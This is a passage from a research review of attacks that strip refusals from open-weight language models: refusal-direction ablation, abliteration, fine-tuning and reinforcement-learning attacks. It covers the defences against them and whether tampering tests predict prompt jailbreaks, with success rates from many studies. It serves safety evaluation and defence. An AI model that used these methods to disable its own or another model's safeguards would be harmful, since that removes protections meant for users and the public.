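| None added | 53.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 7.13 | 2.07 | 10.4 | 0 / 0 |
| Refusal training | 50.8 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 7.22 | 1.45 | 4.91 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 6.27 | 1.30 | 4.77 | 2,566 / 6 |
| CAT | 36.5 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 7.98 | 0.77 | 7.39 | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | 45.0 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 6.27 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 11 / 11 |
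| ReFAT | 10.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.54 | 0.85 | 7.60 | 1.5 / 1 |

The comparison with refusal training is the most informative because the two methods differ only in subtracting the refusal direction during training. Subtracting it cut GCG's success rate from 28.3% to 13.3% and PAIR's from 29.1% to 11.5%. Training on an internal edit therefore helped against attackers who can only change the text, but the model complied with slightly more harmful requests when there was no attack.

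LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG and worse against PAIR, and it barely reduced the success of ablation. Some of the difference may come from the training data, because Yu and colleagues tested a LAT model that Sheshadri's team had released instead of training one on their own data.

ReFAT needs 2.5 forward and backward passes in total, compared with 22 for LAT and 2,572 for R2D2, so LAT takes about 9 times as many and R2D2 about 1,000 times as many. Yu and colleagues give the ratio for R2D2 as 1,700, which matches the forward passes alone. ReFAT also reduced conversational ability only slightly, with an MT-Bench score of 6.98, compared with 7.24 for the original model and 6.54 for LAT.

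### Is ablation the worst case?

Skipping the search for the most damaging perturbation makes sense if ablation is already close to it. Yu and colleagues claim that it is, based on ranking ablation against 99 random directions, but they did not include perturbations optimised with gradients, which LAT uses.

By a rough calculation, a direction can easily do more damage than the random directions. Activations in Llama-3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with the most damaging direction. The highest similarity among 99 random directions would be about 0.04. If damage is proportional to this similarity, a direction with a similarity of 0.1 would do more damage than almost all of them, but only a tenth of the maximum possible.

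Only directions from the last few layers ranked near the worst, whereas ReFAT removes the feature from about three-quarters of the layers. Also, the published formula for the test adds the refusal direction to the activations, which normally makes a model refuse more. This is probably a notation error, but it makes the ranking harder to interpret.

Even if ablation were the worst perturbation for an ordinary model, it would not be the worst after the model had been trained against it. AutoDAN, which changes only the prompt, succeeded on 28.5% of requests to the ReFAT version of Mistral 7B, compared with 21.1% for ablation. ReFAT recalculates the refusal direction during training but always attacks by removing it, whereas a repeated search for the worst perturbation can find whatever weakness remains.

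### Refusal after latent training

Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2 7B, although it might be expected to spread refusal over many, since the model has to refuse under many perturbations. They compared the ordinary chat model with one trained on perturbed embeddings and one trained with LAT at the fourth layer.

For each model, they took the activation differences between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and split them into components at right angles, ordered by how much of the variance each explained. They then ablated each model's own difference-in-means direction and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. All figures are percentages:

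| Training | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Refusals after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 49 | 5 | 20.4 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 44 | 5 | 38.1 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 16.9 |

The first two components explain about 75% of the variance in the LAT model, compared with 54% in the ordinary one. Abbas and colleagues conclude that this concentration makes the LAT model more vulnerable to its own refusal vector. That vector was also the most effective against the other two models. The LAT model was more resistant than the other two to vectors calculated from those models.

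The LAT model clearly did worse than the one trained on perturbed embeddings. It is much less certain that it did worse than the model with ordinary safety tuning, because the difference is only 18 of the 520 requests and the confidence intervals overlap. The study also covers just one model. But an attacker who downloads a LAT model can calculate the vector from that model, so better resistance to vectors taken from other models is of little use. Xie and colleagues likewise found that LAT gave Llama-3 8B almost no protection. Ablation succeeded on 91.0% of requests with LAT and 92.5% without it.

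### Ablating at random, and more than once

Xie and colleagues developed a defence called DeepRefusal, which calculates the refusal direction once, from the original model, and then removes it from randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. In their preferred setting, each layer has a 50% chance of selection, and so does each token within a selected layer, so the direction is removed from about a quarter of the activations. The training also starts some replies with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and teaches the model to refuse from that point.

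On Llama-3 8B, the defense lowered the success rate of ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%, but on Llama-2 7B it lowered the rate only from 90.4% to 36.9%. The attacker reached 36.9% by recalculating the refusal direction on the defended Llama-2, whereas ablating the direction calculated on the original Llama-2 never worked.

Recalculating the refusal direction from the defended model can produce a weaker attack than using the original model's direction. Xie and colleagues tested both on Llama-3 8B defended with circuit breakers, which disrupt the activations behind harmful answers. Ablation succeeded on 1.2% of requests with the defended model's own direction and 48.0% with the original model's. An evaluator therefore needs to try both.

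Without the harmful openings, training can teach a model to withstand the deletion of its refusal direction but leave it easy to attack through text. When Xie and colleagues left them out, ablation still failed completely on Llama-3 8B, but prefill attacks succeeded on 83.7% of requests and GCG on 50%.

The defence was also sensitive to the amount of ablation during training. In one set of runs, raising the probability of ablation from 0.3 to 0.5 cut the ablation attack's success rate from 73.5% to 3.3%. At 0.7 the success rate fell to zero, but the model refused 40.5% of harmless requests that sound risky, up from 28.5% at 0.5. The defence also lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, a larger drop than in ReFAT's own tests.

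Xie and colleagues call an attack on hidden states "unrealistically strong". That is fair for a model behind an API, but anyone can download all four models they tested.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found a direction whose deletion stopped a model's refusals, then trained the model to refuse without it. They repeated this ten times, keeping all the earlier directions deleted, so the model had to learn another way to refuse each time.

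Deleting all ten directions from the finished Llama-3 8B raised the success rate only from 0% to 1%. A comparison model was trained with only the newest direction deleted in each round, and deleting all ten afterwards raised its success rate to 97%. The comparison model had learned several directions that could cause refusal, but they did not work as backups for one another.

The training also helped against prompt attacks. Across five models and six attacks, the average success rate was 1.6%, compared with 3.3% for Xie's method and 2.1% for LAT. Coalson and Hong optimised three of the attacks separately against each defended model, which makes this a fairly demanding test. The difference from LAT was not statistically significant, but Coalson and Hong's models answered more harmless requests than LAT's did (88.5% against 77.6%). However, an attack that reverses the order of words succeeded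 on 21.5% of requests to Gemma 2 9B.

The model had been trained against the same ten directions that were deleted, so the 1% figure does not apply to an attacker who finds an eleventh. Such a direction may be hard to find. The last five of the ten were barely active on any prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had begun to refuse through a mechanism that no single direction captures.

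### Changing how models learn to refuse

Another group of defences changes the training text rather than the activations. Standard refusals are short and similar, which may be why one direction can control so many of them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained three models on extended refusals instead. All three refused 100% of harmful requests before abliteration. Afterwards, Llama-2 7B still refused 92.7%, Qwen2.5 3B 90.9% and Qwen2.5 1.5B 96.7%. Abliteration also lowered Llama-2's MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8.

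Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation based on the first word of a refusal. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", every example pushes the model's last activation towards the same output token. Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, which roughly counts the directions that carry most of a matrix's weight. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it has a simple form:

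stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse ordinary chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening phrases for the refusals. With more openings, the refusal signal in the activations was less concentrated, and ablating one vector removed fewer refusals. The study did not test attacks that ablate several vectors, which are the obvious response to a signal spread over several directions. Labunets considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence.

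Developers can also add safety measures during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested versions of SmolLM2 1.7B with different safety measures in their pretraining data. The version most resistant to the edit combined four measures: filtering out unsafe text, rewriting some of it as educational material, tagging harmful content and adding refusals. The version with only filtering and rewriting refused more harmful requests than any other before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards.

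Their attack may have been too weak to support firm conclusions. They subtracted each group's average from its activations before looking for the main direction of variation, which removes the difference between harmful and harmless requests that the usual method measures. The edit had no effect on Qwen3 14B, an ordinary open model without these pretraining measures. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked the same model with five methods, and it had one of the lowest scores of the eight undefended models they tested. Qwen3 therefore probably seemed resistant in the first study because of the choice of attack.

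### Attacks adapted to the defence

Anyone who downloads a defended model can study it before choosing an edit. Brugere and colleagues tested this more thoroughly than most, by retraining six published defences and attacking them alongside their own. One of the attacks was Heretic, which automatically searches for the edit that works best on a given model. The table shows some of their results on Qwen2.5 7B. Harm runs from 0 to 1, and coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text:

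| Defence | Harm, standard ablation | Harm, Heretic | Harm, prefill | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.990 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.987 |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.865 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.978 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.538 |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 1.000 |

ART, which also trains a model to refuse after ablation, looks strong against the standard edit, but Heretic undoes much of its benefit and all of LAT's smaller one. AMRA, which is designed to hide the refusal signal behind random substitutes, resists both edits, but only about half of its replies are coherent. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), which introduced AMRA, reported modest gains, with refusal scores after abliteration rising by 2.16 points on Llama-3 8B and 14.70 on Gemma 2 9B.

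ReFAT's poor result fits other teams' experience. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its published results. When Xie and colleagues recalculated the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of requests to Llama-3 8B. Yu and colleagues may have reported better results because they tested ReFAT against a weaker form of ablation. Their ablation succeeded on 53.3% of requests to the undefended Llama-3 8B, compared with 92.5% for Xie's, although the teams used different requests and judges.

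Brugere and colleagues' own defence, INSEP, makes the refusal direction harder to find in the first place. For each activation, let a be its component along the difference-in-means direction. Training reduces the separation between harmful and harmless requests:

separation = (average a for harmful − average a for harmless)² / (variance of a for harmful + variance of a for harmless)

If the averages are 2 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the separation is 4. Moving the averages to 1 and 0.8 reduces the separation to 0.04, so the difference between the averages carries little information about harm. Other parts of the training preserve the model's refusals and its normal answers, so refusal has to depend on something other than this difference.

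INSEP had the best results in this comparison, but its developers chose the tests, retrained the rival defences themselves and did not include Xie's method. They claim that earlier defences faced at most one ablation-type attack, although Xie and colleagues had tried five ways of constructing the direction on Llama-3 8B. The attackers' prompts largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, and no attacker used gradients to search for a new direction on the defended model, a method Wollschläger and colleagues used on ordinary models.

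A defence designed for a different attack may offer very little protection against ablation. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites a test of defences against malicious fine-tuning in which the attacker tried 96 single-layer ablations of Llama-3.1 8B and kept the best. The attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time on the defended models, compared with 99% on the undefended model. Defences against ablation are largely untested against fine-tuning, because Xie and colleagues and Brugere and colleagues both leave it out of their evaluations, even though anyone who can ablate a downloaded model can also fine-tune it.

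## How fine-tuning attacks compare with ablation

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals without anyone having to find the refusal direction. In the simplest version, the attacker supplies harmful requests with compliant answers, and the training software works out which weights to change. At each step, it adjusts the weights to make the example answers more likely:

loss = −average of log P(example answer given request)

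new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss

Ablation needs neither example answers nor a training loop.

The resulting edits also differ in form. Abliteration subtracts r̂r̂ᵀW from each weight matrix W, so every column of the change is a multiple of r̂. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and common kind of fine-tuning, adds the product of two small matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If B has 16 columns, the change can span up to 16 directions, and training can produce different directions for each matrix. Full fine-tuning doesn't have this limit. Fine-tuning can therefore change many features at once, and can strengthen useful ones as well as weaken refusal.

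### How little training it takes

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples overrode many of the safeguards in GPT-3.5 Turbo and an open Llama model. The team's policy brief for Stanford HAI puts the cost of the attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service at $0.20. The models also became more willing to help with harmful tasks that the examples did not cover, such as writing malware. The team concluded that the training had exposed behaviour the models already had rather than adding new behaviour, which is similar to what ablation does.

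Reinforcement learning can remove safety training without example answers. In GRP-Obliteration (Microsoft, 2026), the model writes several replies to a harmful request, a judge model scores them on how directly they carry it out, and training favours the high-scoring replies. Training on a single, fairly mild request undid the safety training of 15 open-weight models. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, became more compliant in every category of a broad benchmark of unsafe requests. Although the attack needs only one request, the attacker must also have a judge model and enough computing power to generate and score the replies.

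### Which stages of refusal an attack disturbs

Two fine-tuning attacks can produce equally harmful models through different internal mechanisms. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked Llama-2 7B with ten examples at a time. One attack used harmful requests with compliant answers, and the other trained the model to adopt a new identity and introduce itself at the start of each reply. On a five-point harmfulness scale, the original model scored close to 1 and both attacked models scored about 4.5.

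The team divided refusal into three stages: recognising a harmful request, opening the reply with a refusal, and finishing the reply without harmful content. To study recognition, they calculated the difference-in-means vector at the last token of the prompt, much as Arditi and colleagues did. They then tested how well the original model's vector separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the attacked models.

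After the identity attack, the vector worked about as well as before at every layer. Training on harmful examples left it working well in the middle layers but made it much less accurate beyond layer 19. The identity attack therefore stopped refusals while preserving a distinction that ablation removes.

Both attacks changed how replies began. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Training on harmful examples lowered the logits of common refusal openings such as "Sorry" by 7.0 on average, and the identity attack lowered them by 3.9. Both raised the logits of compliant openings by about 4.

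The attacks also damaged the final stage. Even when Leong and colleagues forced the attacked models to begin with up to 50 tokens of a refusal, the models still gave unsafe replies about half as often as they did without the forced opening. The identity attack damaged this stage more than the harmful examples did. Adding a safety-oriented system prompt helped only slightly. The experiments cover a single model, so the layer numbers may not apply to others, but the results show that fine-tuning attacks don't all share one mechanism.

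### Does the refusal direction move or disappear?

Newer evidence suggests that fine-tuning usually weakens and partly moves the signal along the refusal direction without erasing it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. The fine-tuning datasets were ordinary and not meant to cause harm, yet compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions. Alpaca's everyday instructions weakened refusals in all 21 models trained on them with LoRA in the main experiment. School maths problems weakened refusals only in OLMo 2 13B.

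For each original model, the team trained linear classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They measured how much of the separation remained:

separation = (average score for harmful − average score for harmless) / pooled standard deviation

retention = separation after fine-tuning / separation before

A retention of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation unchanged. The team also calculated retention along the two difference-in-means directions that earlier researchers had identified. These are the medians:

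| Direction, from the original model | Versions with weakened refusals | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, at the last token of the request | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Refusal, at the last template token | 0.43 | 0.88 |

The fine-tuned models still represented harmful requests as distinct from harmless ones, but much of the difference had disappeared by the point where the reply begins. Ablation, by contrast, leaves no difference along the refusal direction. In the fine-tuned models, a randomly chosen harmful request still scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 98% of the time at the last template token. This may be why Leong and colleagues saw no change after the identity attack. They measured how accurately the vector classified requests, and accuracy can stay high while the difference shrinks.

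When Cao and colleagues trained new classifiers on the versions with weakened refusals, retention at the last template token was 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the original classifiers. Retraining recovered the part of the signal that fine-tuning had moved, but not the rest.

These measurements don't establish that the smaller gap caused the extra compliance, and the team makes no causal claim. Fine-tuning on replies normally causes some change at that token, because the model computes the first word of its reply there. A classifier for the length of the request, which has nothing to do with harm, also lost accuracy. But the harmfulness signal followed compliance much more closely than the length signal did. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is at 0 and its average harmful request is at 1, harmful requests that the versions with weakened refusals still refused had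 a median position of 0.62, and those they answered had a median of 0.39.

Attempts to stop the refusal direction from drifting during fine-tuning provide better evidence about whether the drift causes the loss of refusals. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the angle between the original refusal direction and the current one during training, then added a penalty that keeps activations' projections onto the direction stable, which reduced the safety damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects a wider set of safety-related components during fine-tuning and also produced safer models. Both results suggest that the drift contributes to the loss of refusals. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned model's weights, the reverse of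 abliteration.

### Fine-tuning through a provider

Someone with open weights can train on any data, but a customer fine-tuning a closed model must submit the data to the provider, which can reject it and can also test the resulting model. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a training job fails if screening finds harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft tests the finished model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes checks on all fine-tuned models. Screening can also block legitimate work. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer complained that the company had rejected a training file as unsafe even though the file complied with every policy.

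The ten openly harmful examples from 2023 would probably fail this kind of screening. But OpenAI's fine-tuning guide still sets the minimum at ten examples, and attackers can use data that looks harmless. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran several attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, 1% of the examples were malicious, and the tool flagged only examples from the other 99%.

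*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reported that, despite moderation, fine-tuning could remove the safeguards from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune. Providers may have improved their checks since. But Cao and colleagues found that even ordinary data can weaken refusals, at least in open models, and a filter for harmful text would not flag such data. A provider would have to test the fine-tuned model or monitor its use to detect the problem.

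OpenAI is also shutting down its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its timeline, organisations that had never used the service lost access to training on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers will lose access to training on 6 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on 14 January. An attacker without an existing account therefore can't use the service, regardless of what its screening would let through.

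### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They did it because developers usually report how often the released model refuses harmful requests, but a determined attacker would modify it first.

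The study assumes an attacker who knows machine learning well, has strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect specialised data. The attacker can spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is more than 200 times what it cost Anthropic's team to abliterate GLM-5.3.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it for two kinds of dangerous work. For biology, they combined specialist datasets with practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal, a browser and 264 capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles with a hidden answer).

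The results were compared with those of OpenAI's closed model o3, in a version without refusals for biology, and of the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These three open models were not fine-tuned, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could get from them.

The training made a large difference on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

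The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches. An attacker could retry, but the model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical on a private copy of some software, but would be hard to make unnoticed on a live system.

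Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model would add little, if anything, to the biological capabilities already available from open models. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The team acknowledged that its datasets were small, its tools were simple and most of its tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

METR (2025), an outside evaluation group, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI said it had internal thresholds for high biological and chemical risk but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came. The "worst case" in the title covers only the attacker the study assumes. METR noted that the study excludes better-resourced actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights.

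The comparison is also out of date. OpenAI will retire o3 on 11 December 2026, and the newer GLM-5.3 can already build working browser exploits. The finding that gpt-oss added little in 2025 doesn't show what fine-tuning would do to a stronger open model now.

### What an ablation test would miss

Ablation adds no skill, so it would not have helped in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which gpt-oss never refused. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an ablation test without a browser would have missed the browser's contribution.

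Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, compared ablation with fine-tuning directly on three small Qwen2.5 models. They scored the models on legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and counted how often they complied with misuse requests outside that work. Both measures run from 0 to 1:

| Change to the model | Security score | Compliance with misuse requests |
|---|---|---|
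| None | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Removing one refusal direction | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| LoRA training on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Removing the direction made the models much more willing to help with misuse but hardly better at the tasks, while training on the tasks made them much better but hardly more willing. An attacker with the weights could do both, so an evaluator who tested only ablation would see the increased willingness but miss the skill that training adds.

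That added skill varies widely. These models have at most 3 billion parameters, and their 240 security training examples may have resembled the test tasks, so training could improve their results a lot. OpenAI's much larger model gained almost nothing from its cybersecurity training, which the team attributed to the model's extensive earlier training for similar work. An evaluator can't determine from an ablation test which of these cases a new model resembles.

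## Does failure under tampering predict failure under prompts?

A company that keeps its model's weights private mainly has to worry about harmful prompts, but testing with prompts can miss the worst ones. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators should also edit a model's activations and weights, even if users can't. They found that some of these edits help predict how well a model withstands harmful prompts. However, they worked mostly with models that had unlearned dangerous biology, and they did not test ablation.

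### Testing beyond the expected load

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² possible strings of 20 tokens. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. No evaluator can try every prompt, so a search gives only a lower bound:

worst result found ≤ worst result that any prompt can cause

Engineers similarly cannot foresee every load on a building, so they design it to hold several times the expected weight. Casper argues that AI evaluators should test with a similar margin. If a model keeps refusing even when an evaluator can rewrite its activations or weights, someone who can only write prompts should find it much harder to make the model fail.

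Tampering also takes little compute. Che and colleagues used between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes to develop a GCG attack, while none of their fine-tuning attacks took more than 50 training steps.

The analogy's weakness is that a safety factor involves more of the same stress, while deleting a refusal direction is a different kind of stress from prompting. A floor that holds five times the expected weight will hold the expected weight, because the smaller load is part of the larger one, but that is weak evidence of how the floor will behave in a fire. Similarly, a prompt can push a model into another language or activate features that favour compliance, and deleting one direction does neither. Che and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms, though both could still expose the same weak models.

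### When withstanding one attack rules out another

A guarantee is possible if one set of attacks contains the other. Let P be the set of all prompt attacks, and F the set of everything an attacker with full access can do. Someone with full access can leave the model alone and type a prompt, so F contains P. With S(a, r) = 1 when attack a succeeds on request r:

maximum over a in F of S(a, r) ≥ maximum over a in P of S(a, r)

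Adding more attacks to a set cannot lower its maximum. A model that withstood every attack in F would therefore withstand every prompt.

Ablation is only one attack in F. Call it d. Then:

S(d, r) ≤ maximum over a in F of S(a, r)

This gives ablation and the best prompt the same upper limit on success, but it doesn't determine which succeeds more often. A model can withstand ablation and still fail under a prompt. GCG succeeded more often than ablation on the Llama-3 8B that Yu and colleagues trained with ReFAT (13.3% against 10.4%). Arditi and colleagues found the same for Llama-2 7B with its default system prompt (34.5% against 22.6%).

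An evaluator can try more edits, but a search through F, like a search through prompts, may miss the worst attack. Applying several attacks at once doesn't solve this either. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) abliterated two versions of Llama-3.1 8B and then added a prefill. One version had been defended with SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities, and the other with TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. On AdvBench, adding the prefill lowered the attack success rate from 96% to 88% for the SEAM model and from 62% to 43% for the TAR model.

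The extra attack made the test easier to pass. The nested-set argument applies to an attacker who can choose between attacks and keep the best result, but not to one who always combines them.

### Sixty-five models that had unlearned biology

No practical tampering test gives a guarantee, so the case for using one on a hosted model depends on how well it predicts failure under prompts. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B, training it to lose knowledge of biology that could help someone build a weapon and keep the rest of its knowledge. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one model from another team, for a total of 65 models.

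They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%. They also gave each model an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (drop in biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

The original model scored 70% on the biology questions. Representation rerouting (RR), the most successful method, lowered that to 26% and reduced the model's general ability by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. RR's score was therefore (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96.

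The team then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the text: GCG, PAIR, AutoPrompt (another gradient-guided search), BEAST (which searches for tokens to which the model assigns high probability) and a prefix the researchers wrote by hand.

The six tampering attacks were:

- an optimised change to the input embeddings
- an optimised change to the activations at layer 5
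- pruning, which removed the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least
- LoRA fine-tuning on unrelated text
- LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers
- full fine-tuning on biology papers

Each attack had to work on all the questions at once, which makes it more likely that a success reflects recovered knowledge than a trick that forces one answer. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, in per cent, for the best checkpoint from each method:

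| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |

TAR looks robust, but the TAR and GradDiff models often struggled to write fluent text.

#### A cautious estimate

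The better of the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers matched or beat the best input-space attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a conservative estimate of what prompts might achieve.

One training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A single step is too little to teach the subject, so the models probably still had the knowledge before fine-tuning, as models usually do after refusal training.

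But the estimate is very loose. Tampering raised the RR model's accuracy by 40 points, while the best input-space attack raised it by 2. Tampering results can also rank models in the wrong order. RMU resisted tampering better than RR, with a gain of 31 points, but was more vulnerable to prompts, with a gain of 8. A company using only the tampering results to choose between them for a hosted service would have picked the worse one.

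The team also tried an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private, so that only the members affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. This attack is a better test than the other input-space attacks because most of the team could not have designed the study around it. There were also five exceptions instead of one, so the estimate isn't a guarantee even for close relatives of a single model.

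#### Attacks that rise and fall together

A cautious estimate need not be a good predictor. Tampering success tended to rise and fall with prompt success mostly for the milder attacks: changes to embeddings or activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on unrelated text. The correlations were weaker with the institute's private attack, and only those for pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text remained clear. The evidence that tampering gives a cautious estimate therefore comes largely from different attacks than the evidence that it predicts failure under prompts.

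The 65 results are also not independent. Eight checkpoints from one training run are successive stages of the same model, so they contain much less information than eight separate models would. The team reports p-values but says they are only a guide to the geometry of the data.

To look for common weaknesses, Che and colleagues listed each model's gains from the 11 attacks. They then used principal component analysis to find a few combined scores that could nearly reproduce the full lists. Three scores accounted for 89% of the variation. The team gave more weight to models with high unlearning scores so that broken models would not dominate.

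This suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses, but some of the result comes from the choice of attacks. The input-space attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, so five of the 11 numbers were nearly duplicates. Attacks with large gains probably also counted for more, because the team describes centring the numbers but not putting them on a common scale. The most important component separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology papers from all the others, which suggests that those two find something different.

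#### How much tampering adds to a prediction

An evaluator will normally have some prompt results, so Che and colleagues asked whether adding tampering results improves a forecast based on prompt results alone. They fitted linear regressions to predict the success of the worst input-space attack on each model. To make the test realistic, they fitted each regression without any models from one unlearning method, then predicted the results for that method.

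Predictions based on four attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with actual results when all four were input-space attacks, and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. Squaring these correlations gives the rough share of variation explained, which rose from 59% to 69%.

Some of that improvement may come from having more sets to choose from. The team compared the best set of four input-space attacks with the best set of four attacks of any kind. Holding out one input-space attack left five (including the institute's), which make five possible sets. Adding six tampering attacks makes 330 possible sets, including the original five. The best of the 330 can't be worse than the best of the five, and it would probably look somewhat better even if the tampering results were noise.

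The researchers think their comparison, if anything, understates how useful tampering tests are. Their two strongest input-space attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, correlated at 0.88, so results from one predicted results from the other well. A new real-world attack might be less similar to known ones, in which case a tampering test might add more information. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

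Tampering results did not help predict the average success of input-space attacks. A company that wants to know how well its model will resist typical users' jailbreaks (its plausible-case robustness) would do better to test more jailbreaks than to run tampering attacks.

The predictions also transferred poorly when the team used the institute's own biology questions instead of WMDP-Bio. The results of most tampering attacks then added little to what the model's ordinary WMDP-Bio score already predicted. The exceptions were again pruning and fine-tuning on unrelated text.

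### Refusals instead of lost knowledge

Ablation removes refusals, so a second experiment by Che and colleagues is more relevant here. They ran similar attacks on nine published versions of Llama-3 8B and measured compliance with harmful requests. Eight versions had safety training, in most cases designed to make refusals more robust, and the ninth was uncensored.

Fine-tuning again did better than the best of the five input-space attacks on every model except the uncensored one, which had few refusals left to remove. But the team found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of those five attacks. Tampering results did correlate with the success of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by Haize Labs. With only nine models, neither finding is strong, and there is no good reason to trust the correlation with Cascade more than the lack of a clear one with the other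 attacks.

Three components explained 96% of the variation among these nine models. This is higher than 89%, but nine models can vary in at most eight independent ways, so a few components will explain more of the variation than they would in a larger set.

### One base model

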